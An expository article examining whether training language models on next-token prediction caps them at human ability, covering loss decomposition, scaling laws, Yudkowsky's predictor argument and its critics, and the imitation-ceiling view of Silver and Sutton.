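# Whether next-token prediction loss caps capability at the human level

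## What prediction loss measures and what human level can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, adjusting it to give more probability to what the writers actually put next. Researchers disagree about whether this training can make a model more capable than the people who wrote the text. The answer matters for how capable larger models of the same kind can become, and for forecasts of AI progress based on computing power.

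The disagreement is partly about what the terms mean. "Human level" can refer to at least three points on the scale developers use to measure prediction, and "better than humans" has at least four meanings.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. In the models examined in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), a token averages four to five characters, and one of the models has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Next-token prediction means training a model to assign probabilities to the next token given the text before it. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08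 to "that". To write text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The textbook also points out that a model can learn a lot from predicting the next token, since finishing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic and finishing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about literature.

The training score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average penalty per token. Each penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, a probability of 0.08 gives 2.53, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The loss therefore measures how improbable the actual text was under the model's predictions. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms, and one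 nat is about 1.44 bits. Some papers instead report perplexity, which converts the loss into an equivalent number of equally likely options.

A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a loss of $\ln V$. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses this loss as its baseline. For a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, it is 11.5 nats.

### Entropy and divergence

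No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. Let $p(y)$ be the true probability that token $y$ follows a given context and $q(y)$ the model's probability for it. The expected loss in that context is

$$L=-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$ splits it in two:

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{entropy of the text}}+\underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{divergence of the model from the text}}.$$

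Averaging both terms over all contexts gives the loss on the whole body of text. The entropy depends only on the text, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) stresses. It is called the irreducible loss because no change to the model can reduce it. The divergence (Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence) is the reducible loss. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

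If only two tokens can follow a context, with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.611 nats. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693 nats, so its divergence from the true distribution is 0.082. A model that correctly favors the more common token but overestimates its probability, at 0.9 and 0.1, has a higher expected loss of 0.765. The loss rewards accurate probabilities, including for the rarer token.

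A model can get the odds right on average and still predict very badly. In the standard sense used in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), a model is calibrated if its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. A model that ignored the context and gave every word its overall frequency in the language would be calibrated. For a calibrated model, the reducible loss is exactly the information in the context that it doesn't use. When Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo tried to correct the probabilities of 45 public models, the loss fell by less than 0.34% in every case. Their method could have missed some miscalibration, but the result suggests that unused information adds far more to these models' loss than miscalibration does.

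The irreducible part of the loss depends on how much preceding text the predictor can see. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next character of a passage, and he judged that his results leveled off once the guessers had seen about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models. On web text, the loss per character was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, though on poems it seemed to level off. A model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy, so these measurements don't show how low the entropy is.

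### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as developers enlarge a model and feed it more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss after training, $N$ is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which the paper interprets as the entropy of natural text. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, which would remain even after perfect training. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

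The 2022 fit gave $E=1.69$ nats per token, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are $E=1.82$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $\alpha=0.348$ and $\beta=0.366$. With this $\alpha$, doubling the parameters reduces the size term by about a fifth.

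The correction barely changes the predicted loss, but it lowers the estimate of how much is left to learn by about 30%. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.97 nats, of which 0.16 is above the floor and therefore reducible. The original fit, with its unrounded values, gives 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 is reducible.

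Later work has left the curve uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found other curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. Extended to larger scales, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss. Any value of $E$ is thus an extrapolation with considerable uncertainty.

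With that caution, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one character of English) for predictors that see 512 bytes of context. The best model they measured under those conditions, Kimi-K2-Base, scored 0.638. If the floor is right, perfect prediction would remove about 7% of that model's loss. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, we can't tell from it which tokens the 7% comes from, or what a model would have to know to remove it.

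### Base models, further training and temperature

Kimi-K2-Base is a base model, meaning it was trained only on next-token prediction. The assistants that most people use have had further training. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earn high ratings.

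These steps rely on imitation to different degrees. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, still counts training on custom-written answers as imitation, in this case of the paid workers who wrote them. Training on ratings changes the target from what people write to what they judge to be good, and people can often recognise quality that they could not produce. A program that learns chess by playing against itself learns from who won, without any human judgement.

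We therefore cannot tell from a finished assistant's performance alone what next-token prediction allows. People also disagree about how much the later steps matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* recounts an exchange in which the journalist Kelsey Piper cited these steps as a reason to see AIs as more than next-token predictors, and commenters replied that the steps are extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction.

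A second adjustment comes when a trained model writes. The network produces a score $s(w)$ for each token $w$, and a setting called temperature, $T$, controls how the program turns scores into probabilities. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, describes it as controlling the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$P_T(w)=\frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'}e^{s(w')/T}}.$$

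At temperature $T=1$, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first comes up 70% of the time at temperature 1, 84% of the time at 0.5 and practically always near 0. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model or its loss, which developers compute at temperature 1. But a model whose probabilities matched human text perfectly would stop writing like the human population as soon as someone lowered the temperature.

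### Three places to put human level on the loss scale

The scaling law has no term for human ability, so placing "human level" on the loss scale requires an outside comparison. Writers have used three such comparisons.

One meaning of "human level" is the loss a person would score as a predictor. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) defines this loss the same way as for a model, as the average negative log probability that a person gives to the true next token. Since nobody can write out probabilities for 50,000 tokens, the team showed participants two candidate tokens at a time, asked how likely each was to be the real one, and estimated the loss from the ratios. They found that people are worse at this task than language models.

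Another is the loss at which nobody can tell the model's text from human text. This depends on the divergence, and on how much text the judge gets to read. Suppose a model's divergence is 0.082 nats per token, as in the two-token example. An ideal judge who knew both sets of probabilities would gain 0.082 nats of evidence, on average, from each token of a human-written passage. Starting from even odds, the judge would be 100 to 1 sure of its origin after about 56 tokens. Half the divergence would double the amount of text needed, and only a divergence of zero would defeat the judge at every length. (Some forecasters use this count of tokens, under the name k-performance, to set a target for AI.)

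People write human text effortlessly but predict other people's text badly, so human-level writing and human-level prediction are far apart. Confusing the two has produced at least one widely repeated figure. A 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro gave humans a perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3, which made people look like the better predictors. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a 2017 study in which people rated sentences from "clearly inhuman" to "clearly human" but did not predict any text. The researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexity of some weak models, then extended it far beyond the data. The 12 was a rough guess at the perplexity of a model whose sentences pass for human.

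The remaining candidate for human level is the loss at which a model can do a given job. That loss depends on the job, and for some jobs it may not exist. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes tasks that can be done well enough only at a loss below the irreducible floor, which no amount of scaling can reach. The loss also depends on which humans the model is compared with. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which put it between the average human rater at 34.5% and the average expert at 89.8%. A lower loss also does not guarantee better results in every subject. Chinchilla predicted text better than its larger predecessor Gopher on every part of a broad test collection, but did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects, including college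 mathematics and formal logic.

### Four grades of superhuman performance

Loss compares a model's probabilities with what people wrote. To ask whether a model is better than people, one has to compare its answers, and theirs, with what is true. Cunningham does this with four grades. Let $a(q)$ be the correct answer to question $q$, $\bar a(q)$ the model's answer and $\hat a_i(q)$ the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people. The model's error is $\mathbb{E}[(a(q)-\bar a(q))^2]$, the average squared distance from the truth over some set of questions. To earn a grade, this error must be no larger than:

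- weak, the average person's error: $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}[(a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2]$
- medium, the error of the averaged answer: $\mathbb{E}\big[\big(a(q)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\hat a_i(q)\big)^2\big]$
- strong, the error of the best single person: $\min_i \mathbb{E}[(a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2]$
- super-strong, the error of whoever is best on each question: $\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i (a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2\big]$

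(Cunningham's own last formula takes the minimum over signed differences, but its label, "error of best human by question", makes the intention clear.)

Suppose three people and a model answer three questions whose correct answers are 10, 20 and 30.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
| Ada | 10 | 23 | 33 | 6 |
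| Ben | 13 | 20 | 36 | 15 |
| Cara | 16 | 26 | 30 | 24 |
| Averaged answer | 13 | 23 | 33 | 9 |
| Best person on each question | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Model | 12 | 22 | 32 | 4 |

The model's error of 4 is lower than the average person's (15), the averaged answer's (9) and that of the best single person, Ada (6), so it meets the weak, medium and strong grades respectively. It fails the super-strong grade because on every question somebody knew the exact answer and the model did not. The model is a better choice than Ada for a user who has to pick one adviser for all three questions, but a user who could always find the right person to ask would not need it.

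Cunningham notes that the medium and strong grades have no fixed order, as a small change to the example shows. All the mistakes in the example are too high, so averaging cannot cancel them. If Cara's two mistakes and Ben's answer to the third question were instead too low by the same amounts, each person's error would stay the same, but the averaged answers would become 9, 19 and 29, with an error of 1. The model, whose error remains 4, would still beat the best person but lose to the three people's averaged answers.

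### The two views

On one view, next-token prediction does not cap capability at the human level, because predicting text well requires modelling both the writer and the events and facts the writer reports. Modelling these better still lowers the loss after a model has surpassed every writer, so prediction alone could take it beyond human ability.

On the other view, a model trained to predict human text can at best match the people who wrote it, because a model with zero divergence from that text reproduces human writing, including its mistakes, and training on the loss can't improve it further. People who accept this limit, called the imitation ceiling, expect abilities beyond it to come from another training signal, such as rewards for correct answers.

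## The argument that predicting human text is harder than writing it

The best-known argument against a human ceiling appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was answering people who reason that a model trained to imitate human text has no use for abilities that humans lack. One reader of the essay reported hearing skilled Google engineers argue that even enormous networks must stop at human level because the internet is at human level.

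The argument has three premises:

1. Predicting a piece of text can take more ability than writing it.
2. The internet contains a lot of text of this kind.
3. Training changes the model in whatever way lowers its loss on that text.

If these hold, a model with exactly human ability could still reduce its loss by becoming more capable, so training keeps pushing it to improve. Yudkowsky also drew the stronger conclusion that the training task is harder than being a human and that it would be surprising if a system built to solve it thought the way humans do. Readers have mostly accepted the first conclusion and argued about the second.

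### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list chose two primes and multiplied them. A model reads the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Hashes pose the same problem. A hash function turns a text into a scrambled string, and cryptographers design it so that nobody can recover the text from the string. Anyone with a computer can write down a hash followed by the original text, but a model would have to break the function to predict the text from the hash.

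The order matters because if the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply them. Tom Shlomi, replying to the essay, noted that ordinary texts also often give an outcome before the events that led to it.

Other text records events that the writer observed but could not have foreseen. Scientists run an experiment because they don't know how it will come out, then write down what happened. A model that has read the methods section has to predict the results. A journalist likewise reports the day's events, which perhaps no human could have predicted.

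The writer may also have had more time. People revise some texts for days, while a model makes each prediction in a single pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky put at roughly 200 steps in sequence for GPT-4. (The example in the essay, a rap battle that takes someone an hour to write, is a weak one, because rappers also improvise. A polished proof would do better.)

The remaining cases concern the writer's mind. A good predictor of human text has to anticipate mistakes that the writers themselves don't see coming. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a real person and correctly guesses which errors that person would make, though she is less error-prone herself. In the most extreme case, someone asked to make up words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo," though any sounds would have done. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after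 reading everything the speaker ever posted online, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. That mind could impersonate the speaker, but it would have to be far more capable than the speaker.

To contrast predicting with imitating, Yudkowsky mentions generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fakes and another tries to tell them from real examples. A network trained this way could fake the hash list by choosing a text, hashing it and printing the hash first. As a commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explains, this trick doesn't help a next-token model. When a real hash appears in training, the hash of a text the model picked itself is almost certainly wrong, so the model does best by spreading its probability evenly over the possible characters. When it later writes such a line, it produces a random string followed by unrelated text. On this task,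 the training leaves the model worse at writing than a person with a laptop, because it measured only how well the model predicted.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, added that a faking network faces a task even harder than prediction if it is given a hash and has to complete the line convincingly. The contrast with GANs therefore holds only when the faking network chooses the whole line.

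### The primes in numbers

Suppose each prime has 50 digits and the writer picked both at random. There are about $7.9\times10^{47}$ primes of that length. A model that cannot factor has little choice but to spread its probability over all of them, so the first prime costs it

$$\log_2(7.9\times10^{47})\approx 159\text{ bits}.$$

A model that can factor the product can compute both primes, which leaves only their order uncertain, so its loss on the first prime is 1 bit. Either model can then predict the second prime with no loss, provided the model can divide the product by the first. Factoring therefore reduces the loss by 158 bits on a line that the writer produced with one multiplication.

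If such a line occurs once per billion tokens (an assumption for the sake of the example), the average saving is

$$\frac{158}{10^9}\approx 1.6\times10^{-7}\text{ bits per token}.$$

Factoring would remove less than a millionth of Chinchilla's reducible loss, which is 0.16 nats, or 0.23 bits, per token under the corrected scaling law. By the same formula, adding about 270,000 parameters to Chinchilla's 70 billion would lower the loss by the same amount.

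So there are three separate claims to check for any superhuman ability:

- **Rewarded:** a model with the ability would have a lower loss.
- **Learnable:** the reward is large enough, and begins early enough, for training to find the ability.
- **Attainable:** a network of the given design and size could have the ability at all.

Yudkowsky's cases show that the loss rewards many abilities beyond the human level, but they give much less evidence about whether a model could acquire those abilities.

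### Noise and structure

Even when predicting something is harder than simulating it, training may not reward a model for getting better at predicting it. One commenter compared simulating a coin flip, which only requires landing heads half the time, with predicting an actual flip, which is much harder. But if the preceding text contains no clue about the flip, the best possible prediction is 50–50, which gives a loss of 1 bit, and a more intelligent model would have the same loss.

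The list of primes contains both noise and structure. Even a perfect predictor loses about 317 bits on the product, and these are noise because the writer chose the primes at random. The 158 bits lost on the first prime are structure, because the product already determines that prime.

Most text is less clear-cut. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 restatement of the argument, gives an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a new disease they do not understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctors record both. To predict the word "fever" well, a model has to work out something about the disease that the doctors have not.

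As an invented example, suppose half the patients have worked with bats, and 90% of those develop a fever, compared with 40% of the others. A model that misses the connection predicts a fever with probability 65% for everyone, and its average loss is 0.93 bits per patient. A model that has found the connection has an average loss of 0.72 bits. Understanding the disease a little better than the doctors do therefore lowers the loss by 0.21 bits per patient. A model with a better theory might find that the patient's age or the time since exposure explains part of the remaining 0.72 bits, which otherwise look like noise.

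This affects how to interpret the irreducible loss $E$, which researchers extrapolate from the models they have trained. If none of those models can factor large numbers, the fitted $E$ will include the 158 bits per line, even though they are not noise. The fitted $E$ is the loss that models of that kind seem to be approaching, and the true entropy of the text may be lower.

Some structure may also be impossible to recover from text. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) points out that many different hypotheses about human psychology could fit the same internet text, especially because the text has many authors and many errors. Even a perfect reasoner would then have to spread its probability over these hypotheses. Scientists run experiments to decide between such hypotheses, which a model in training cannot do. The objection is sound but limited, because the training text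 includes the published results of many experiments.

Human errors are a mixture too. In a long reply to Yudkowsky, Jan Kulveit separates systematic errors from random ones. The simplest way for a model to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the person's faulty steps, which takes no more than human ability. Predicting a random error is more like predicting lottery numbers. Kulveit put the invented words in the same category and thought a mind that could guess "mongo" belonged to "the realm of weird and incomprehensible Gods". A model with limited resources would do better to use them elsewhere. Yudkowsky's essay presents guessing such words as perhaps its simplest case, but it is the least useful one, because nobody knows how much of "mongo" is predictable.

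### Which abilities training can find

Training adjusts a network in small steps, using the gradient to find which changes would lower the loss from its current state. It therefore finds an ability most easily when having a little of it already helps. In the disease example, a model that has only partly learned the connection, and gives a fever a probability of 80% for people who work with bats and 50% for everyone else, already gets about four-fifths of the reward.

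Factoring is hard to learn gradually because the usual methods produce the whole factor or nothing, which makes a partly learned method useless. A model whose method found the right prime on one line in a thousand would reduce its average loss by roughly a thousandth of the 158 bits, and only if its confidence matched that low success rate. Lists of small primes might serve as a first step, but the work of factoring grows steeply with the number of digits.

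Two commenters disagreed about this in the case of hashes. One argued that raising the chance of a correct guess from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$ is still an improvement in principle. The other replied that training would select against any strategy that succeeds so rarely, and that the model would end up giving each possible character equal probability. For a real training run, the second commenter is surely right.

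Whether a model can learn a prediction task depends heavily on whether it can improve in small steps. *Implications of predicting the next token*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, notes that the internet also contains strings in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, followed by the decoded text. These look much like hashes followed by their originals. But Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so a model can learn to decode it in small pieces, and each piece improves its predictions.

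The size of the reward also has little to do with how much people value an ability, because the loss counts every token equally. A commenter gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model would care whether it knows the country, but in training, predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much. A rare and valuable skill may lower the loss less than a slight improvement in guessing common words.

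Shlegeris and colleagues found that trained models predict text better than people do. This is mostly evidence of breadth. Kulveit calls GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it models the writing of all humanity, which no single person could do. If every human were assigned one other human to study in depth, Kulveit expects that humanity as a whole would predict significantly better than GPT-4. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was bolder in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, predicting many vastly superhuman capabilities when asked whether a model would reach human-level intelligence internally before its writing matched human writing. But Habryka's examples were remembering more facts, predicting text better and writing code faster, none of which requires deeper reasoning than a person's.

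### What a network can attain

To predict the prime factors listed after a 100-digit product, a model would have to factor the product after reading its last digit and before predicting the first digits of a prime. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT "obviously" won't succeed with primes of significant size. He used the example to show that no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of the writer.

One commenter thought the whole argument was irrelevant because there is no reason to think current architectures could ever predict text almost perfectly at a realistic size and with a realistic amount of data. Another replied that the essay answers people who say that models trained on human text cannot surpass humans because they merely imitate, and does not forecast near-perfect prediction. The first commenter still thought that anyone who wants others to worry has to show that such prediction is plausible.

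The reply correctly describes what the essay was meant to prove, but as the commenter says, this leaves the practical question open. Christiano illustrated the gap with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive. We therefore can't infer a system's ability from the difficulty of doing its task perfectly when the system is far from perfect at it.

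Christiano agreed that models would become much smarter than humans in the limit, but asked how they would do their most useful thinking before then. A model might think in order to predict what a person would say, or it might think by predicting what a person would say. For example, one could ask it directly for the outcome of a news story, or have it write out step by step how a person would reason about it. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, which works for the model for the same reason it works for people. Christiano considered this the most useful way to apply models to most economically relevant tasks and expected AI to transform the economy well before the limit. On that view, we cannot tell from the loss function alone how the first models to have large effects will think.

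### Comparing a task with a person

Kulveit agreed with Yudkowsky that prediction is not capped at the human level, but rejected his essay's argument for this. Yudkowsky had called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on "is harder than being an actual human." Kulveit objected that one can compare two tasks, or two levels of performance, but cannot rank a task against a being by difficulty.

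The human task is also no easier than the model's. Neuroscientists increasingly think that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors, a process that Astral Codex Ten describes as a close, though not exact, analogue of next-token prediction. Predicting sensory input perfectly would require understanding everything that can be observed. Kulveit mentions a friend who analyzed data for the discovery of the Higgs boson, work that requires a brain to model the results of enormous numbers of particle collisions. Computing resources and architecture limit what both people and models can do. Kulveit illustrated this by jokingly offering a commenter a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science; the hard task and large reward did not make the commenter any smarter.

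Yudkowsky answered that the sentence meant only that being a human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit replied that this still compared things of different kinds. Yudkowsky then said the essay was aimed at people who think an imitator can't surpass what it imitates. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong, but still thought parts of the essay's argument were invalid.

In 2024 a reviewer on LessWrong accused the essay of a motte-and-bailey, advancing a bold claim and falling back on a modest one when challenged. The title makes the bold claim that GPTs are predictors and not imitators, but the essay's cases support only the modest claim that their training task is prediction. This part of the charge is fair, since a system trained to predict might well work by imitating, as Christiano's question allows. The reviewer found the same pattern in the disputed sentence, where "harder than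 the task of being a human" becomes "being a human is not enough" when challenged.

In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, another commenter defended the essay, arguing that it is about which way the gradient points for a model at roughly human ability, not a mathematical comparison of two tasks. The commenter said that in many cases the gradient points toward greater ability. Someone else read the disputed sentence as saying that predicting text is harder than predicting it as well as a human does, and noted that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this.

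On that reading the argument is valid, but it shows only that the task leaves room above human ability, not that a model will get there. Chess leaves plenty of room above the best humans too, and most players never get near it. The appeal to the gradient also claims slightly more than the cases prove, because a better predictor can exist without small changes to the present one leading toward it. Such changes probably lead to a better predictor for the new disease, but probably not for 50-digit primes.

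### Text that people did not generate

Kulveit named an earlier essay, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* (2022), as the valid form of the argument. The essay observes that people typed the text on the internet but did not determine everything in it. GPT-N, meaning some future model, would have to model whatever caused the text, including the world the writers dealt with. The essay suggests thinking of the internet as written by the whole universe, with humans as the part that touches the keyboard.

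Its main example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. If the training text contains many games Stockfish played against itself, a model that plays chess at a superhuman level will predict the moves better than one that doesn't. Anyone could then use the model as a chess player by giving it the opening of a Stockfish game and playing the move it predicts.

This example avoids most of the problems with Yudkowsky's. It doesn't compare a task with a person, and it doesn't need prediction to be harder than generation, because a model that only equaled its source would already play better than every human. But it supports superhuman capability only up to the level of the superhuman sources in the data, whereas a model could predict the disease and results-section examples better by understanding things that no source understood. The essay also explicitly makes no claim about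 attainability. It says that the architecture may not be capable of holding a good chess engine, but that this would not be because humans wrote the text.

Readers added the example of stock price records, which anyone can copy down but nobody can predict accurately. Here too, it is unclear how much of the difficulty is noise, since nobody knows how much of tomorrow's share price could be predicted from earlier text. More recently, *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them* (Chopra, 2026) lists machine logs and weather data among the things that models learn to predict.

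*Implications of predicting the next token* makes the same argument at greater length. It describes training problems that range from predicting a teenager's repeated word in a forum post to reversing SHA-256, a standard hash function. Much of the difficulty is working out where a passage came from. A good predictor would infer who the author is, and even which keyboard layout the author uses, because the layout makes some typing errors more likely than others. The essay treats models' success at continuing the output of Unix shells and Python interpreters as a sign that they model the processes that produce text, not only human authors. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had earlier made a similar claim about prediction. The essay also notes that the information needed for a prediction is sometimes missing, for example when a story returns to a character whose name last appeared before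 the start of the passage. The model can then only assign sensible probabilities to the likely names.

The 2026 essay also considers text written by language models, which hardly existed when Yudkowsky wrote. The internet is now full of it, and developers who try to filter it out do not catch all of it. The essay argues that a model could predict such text with less computation by drawing on its own workings than by modeling a human author, so training would reward it for recognizing writing by systems like itself. If the models that wrote the text had learned from rewards for correct answers as well as from human writing, some of their text may contain solutions that no person had found. A new model could then pass the human level on those problems by imitation alone, though the ability would have come from the rewards used to train the earlier models.

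## The argument that human-written data sets a ceiling

People who expect a ceiling at the human level give three main reasons. First, the prediction objective rewards a model for matching what people write, even when they are wrong. Second, the data contain only what people have observed or worked out. Third, a finished model no longer learns, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while people use it.

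### Matching human text means matching its errors

A model that matches human text perfectly also matches how often people get things wrong. Suppose people who answer a certain question online give the right answer 60% of the time, a popular misconception 30% of the time and another wrong answer 10% of the time. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.90 nats on the answer, the lowest possible. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 98%, and each wrong one 1%, has an expected loss of 1.85 nats, so training would make it less accurate. At temperature 1, the ideal predictor repeats the misconception 30% of the time. A larger network or more text of the same kind would not change that.

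In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best professional players, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), the engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A perfect predictor of human play would choose the move about that often.

AlphaGo contained a predictor of this kind, a network trained on human games, which also rated the move as very unlikely. The program found the move because it also searched through thousands of possible continuations. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main creators, argued in 2026 that language models have the predictor but lack the search. Graepel said that when they write out their reasoning before answering, the same predictor just runs for longer.

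*AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports an exchange between Graepel and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. Graepel complained that language models keep no inspectable record of their beliefs, do not separate knowledge from reasoning, and often make up explanations afterwards. Duvenaud replied that people have the same faults. Graepel said that people reason well once they have pen and paper and follow the scientific method, and Duvenaud concluded that language models might only need similar tools.

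Move 37 supports Graepel's claim that imitation alone is not enough, since the network trained on human games would almost never have played it. But the search depended on that network, because Go has too many continuations to examine without a way to pick out the promising ones. A predictor that plays at the human level when sampled directly can therefore be a necessary part of a superhuman player.

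The argument also overlooks some of what matching human text involves. A model with the lowest loss matches the probabilities in each context, not those of the average writer. If the preceding text shows that the author is a specialist, the best prediction is what a specialist would answer, without the popular misconception. This raises the ceiling to the level of the best writers. (Exact imitation cannot beat the best source, but a model can sometimes do so by combining many.)

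To match some human-written text, a model must reproduce patterns that the writers did not notice. In the example of the new disease, a model with zero divergence would write case histories in which 90% of the patients who had worked with bats developed a fever, even though the doctors had not noticed the connection. The doctors' beliefs did not affect which patients developed a fever, so their ignorance does not limit the model's predictions.

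The same model would do worse if asked why these patients had a fever. If the doctors blamed bad air, the most likely continuation is that bad air caused the fever. The objective therefore does limit the model, but only where the writers' beliefs decide what comes next. This is true of most explanations and advice, which are much of what people want from a language model.

### What the written record leaves out

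A prompt cannot remove a mistake that every writer makes. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI trained on the thoughts and expert answers of earlier times. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem by spirits, a thousand years ago by God, and three hundred years ago by Newton's laws. People got beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and testing them against the world.

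Silver gives a shorter version in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He argues that a language model released in a world that believed the Earth was flat would remain a flat-earther, even if it kept improving its own code. The model would probably output that the Earth is flat, as he suggests. It is less clear what the model could predict, because that world's texts might also record eclipses, the positions of stars and the lengths of voyages. A round Earth accounts for these records better than a flat one, so training would somewhat favor representing the Earth as round.

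Silver and Sutton mainly argue that existing human data cannot contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people currently understand. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent standard, but think that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. They add that developers have already used most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will, and that a fixed procedure for generating artificial data would help only until the system outgrew it.

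They propose reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives feedback and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error, while software checked the results, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

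Silver and Sutton think the reward has to come from the world. If experts rate a system's proposals before anyone tries them, the system cannot discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. For example, a system that designs cake recipes should learn from people who have eaten the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

Sutton went further in a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He said that language models have no model of the world themselves and instead mimic people who have one. They can predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen." He also said they have no goal, because predicting tokens does not change which tokens arrive. Without a goal, he argued, nothing makes one answer right and another wrong.

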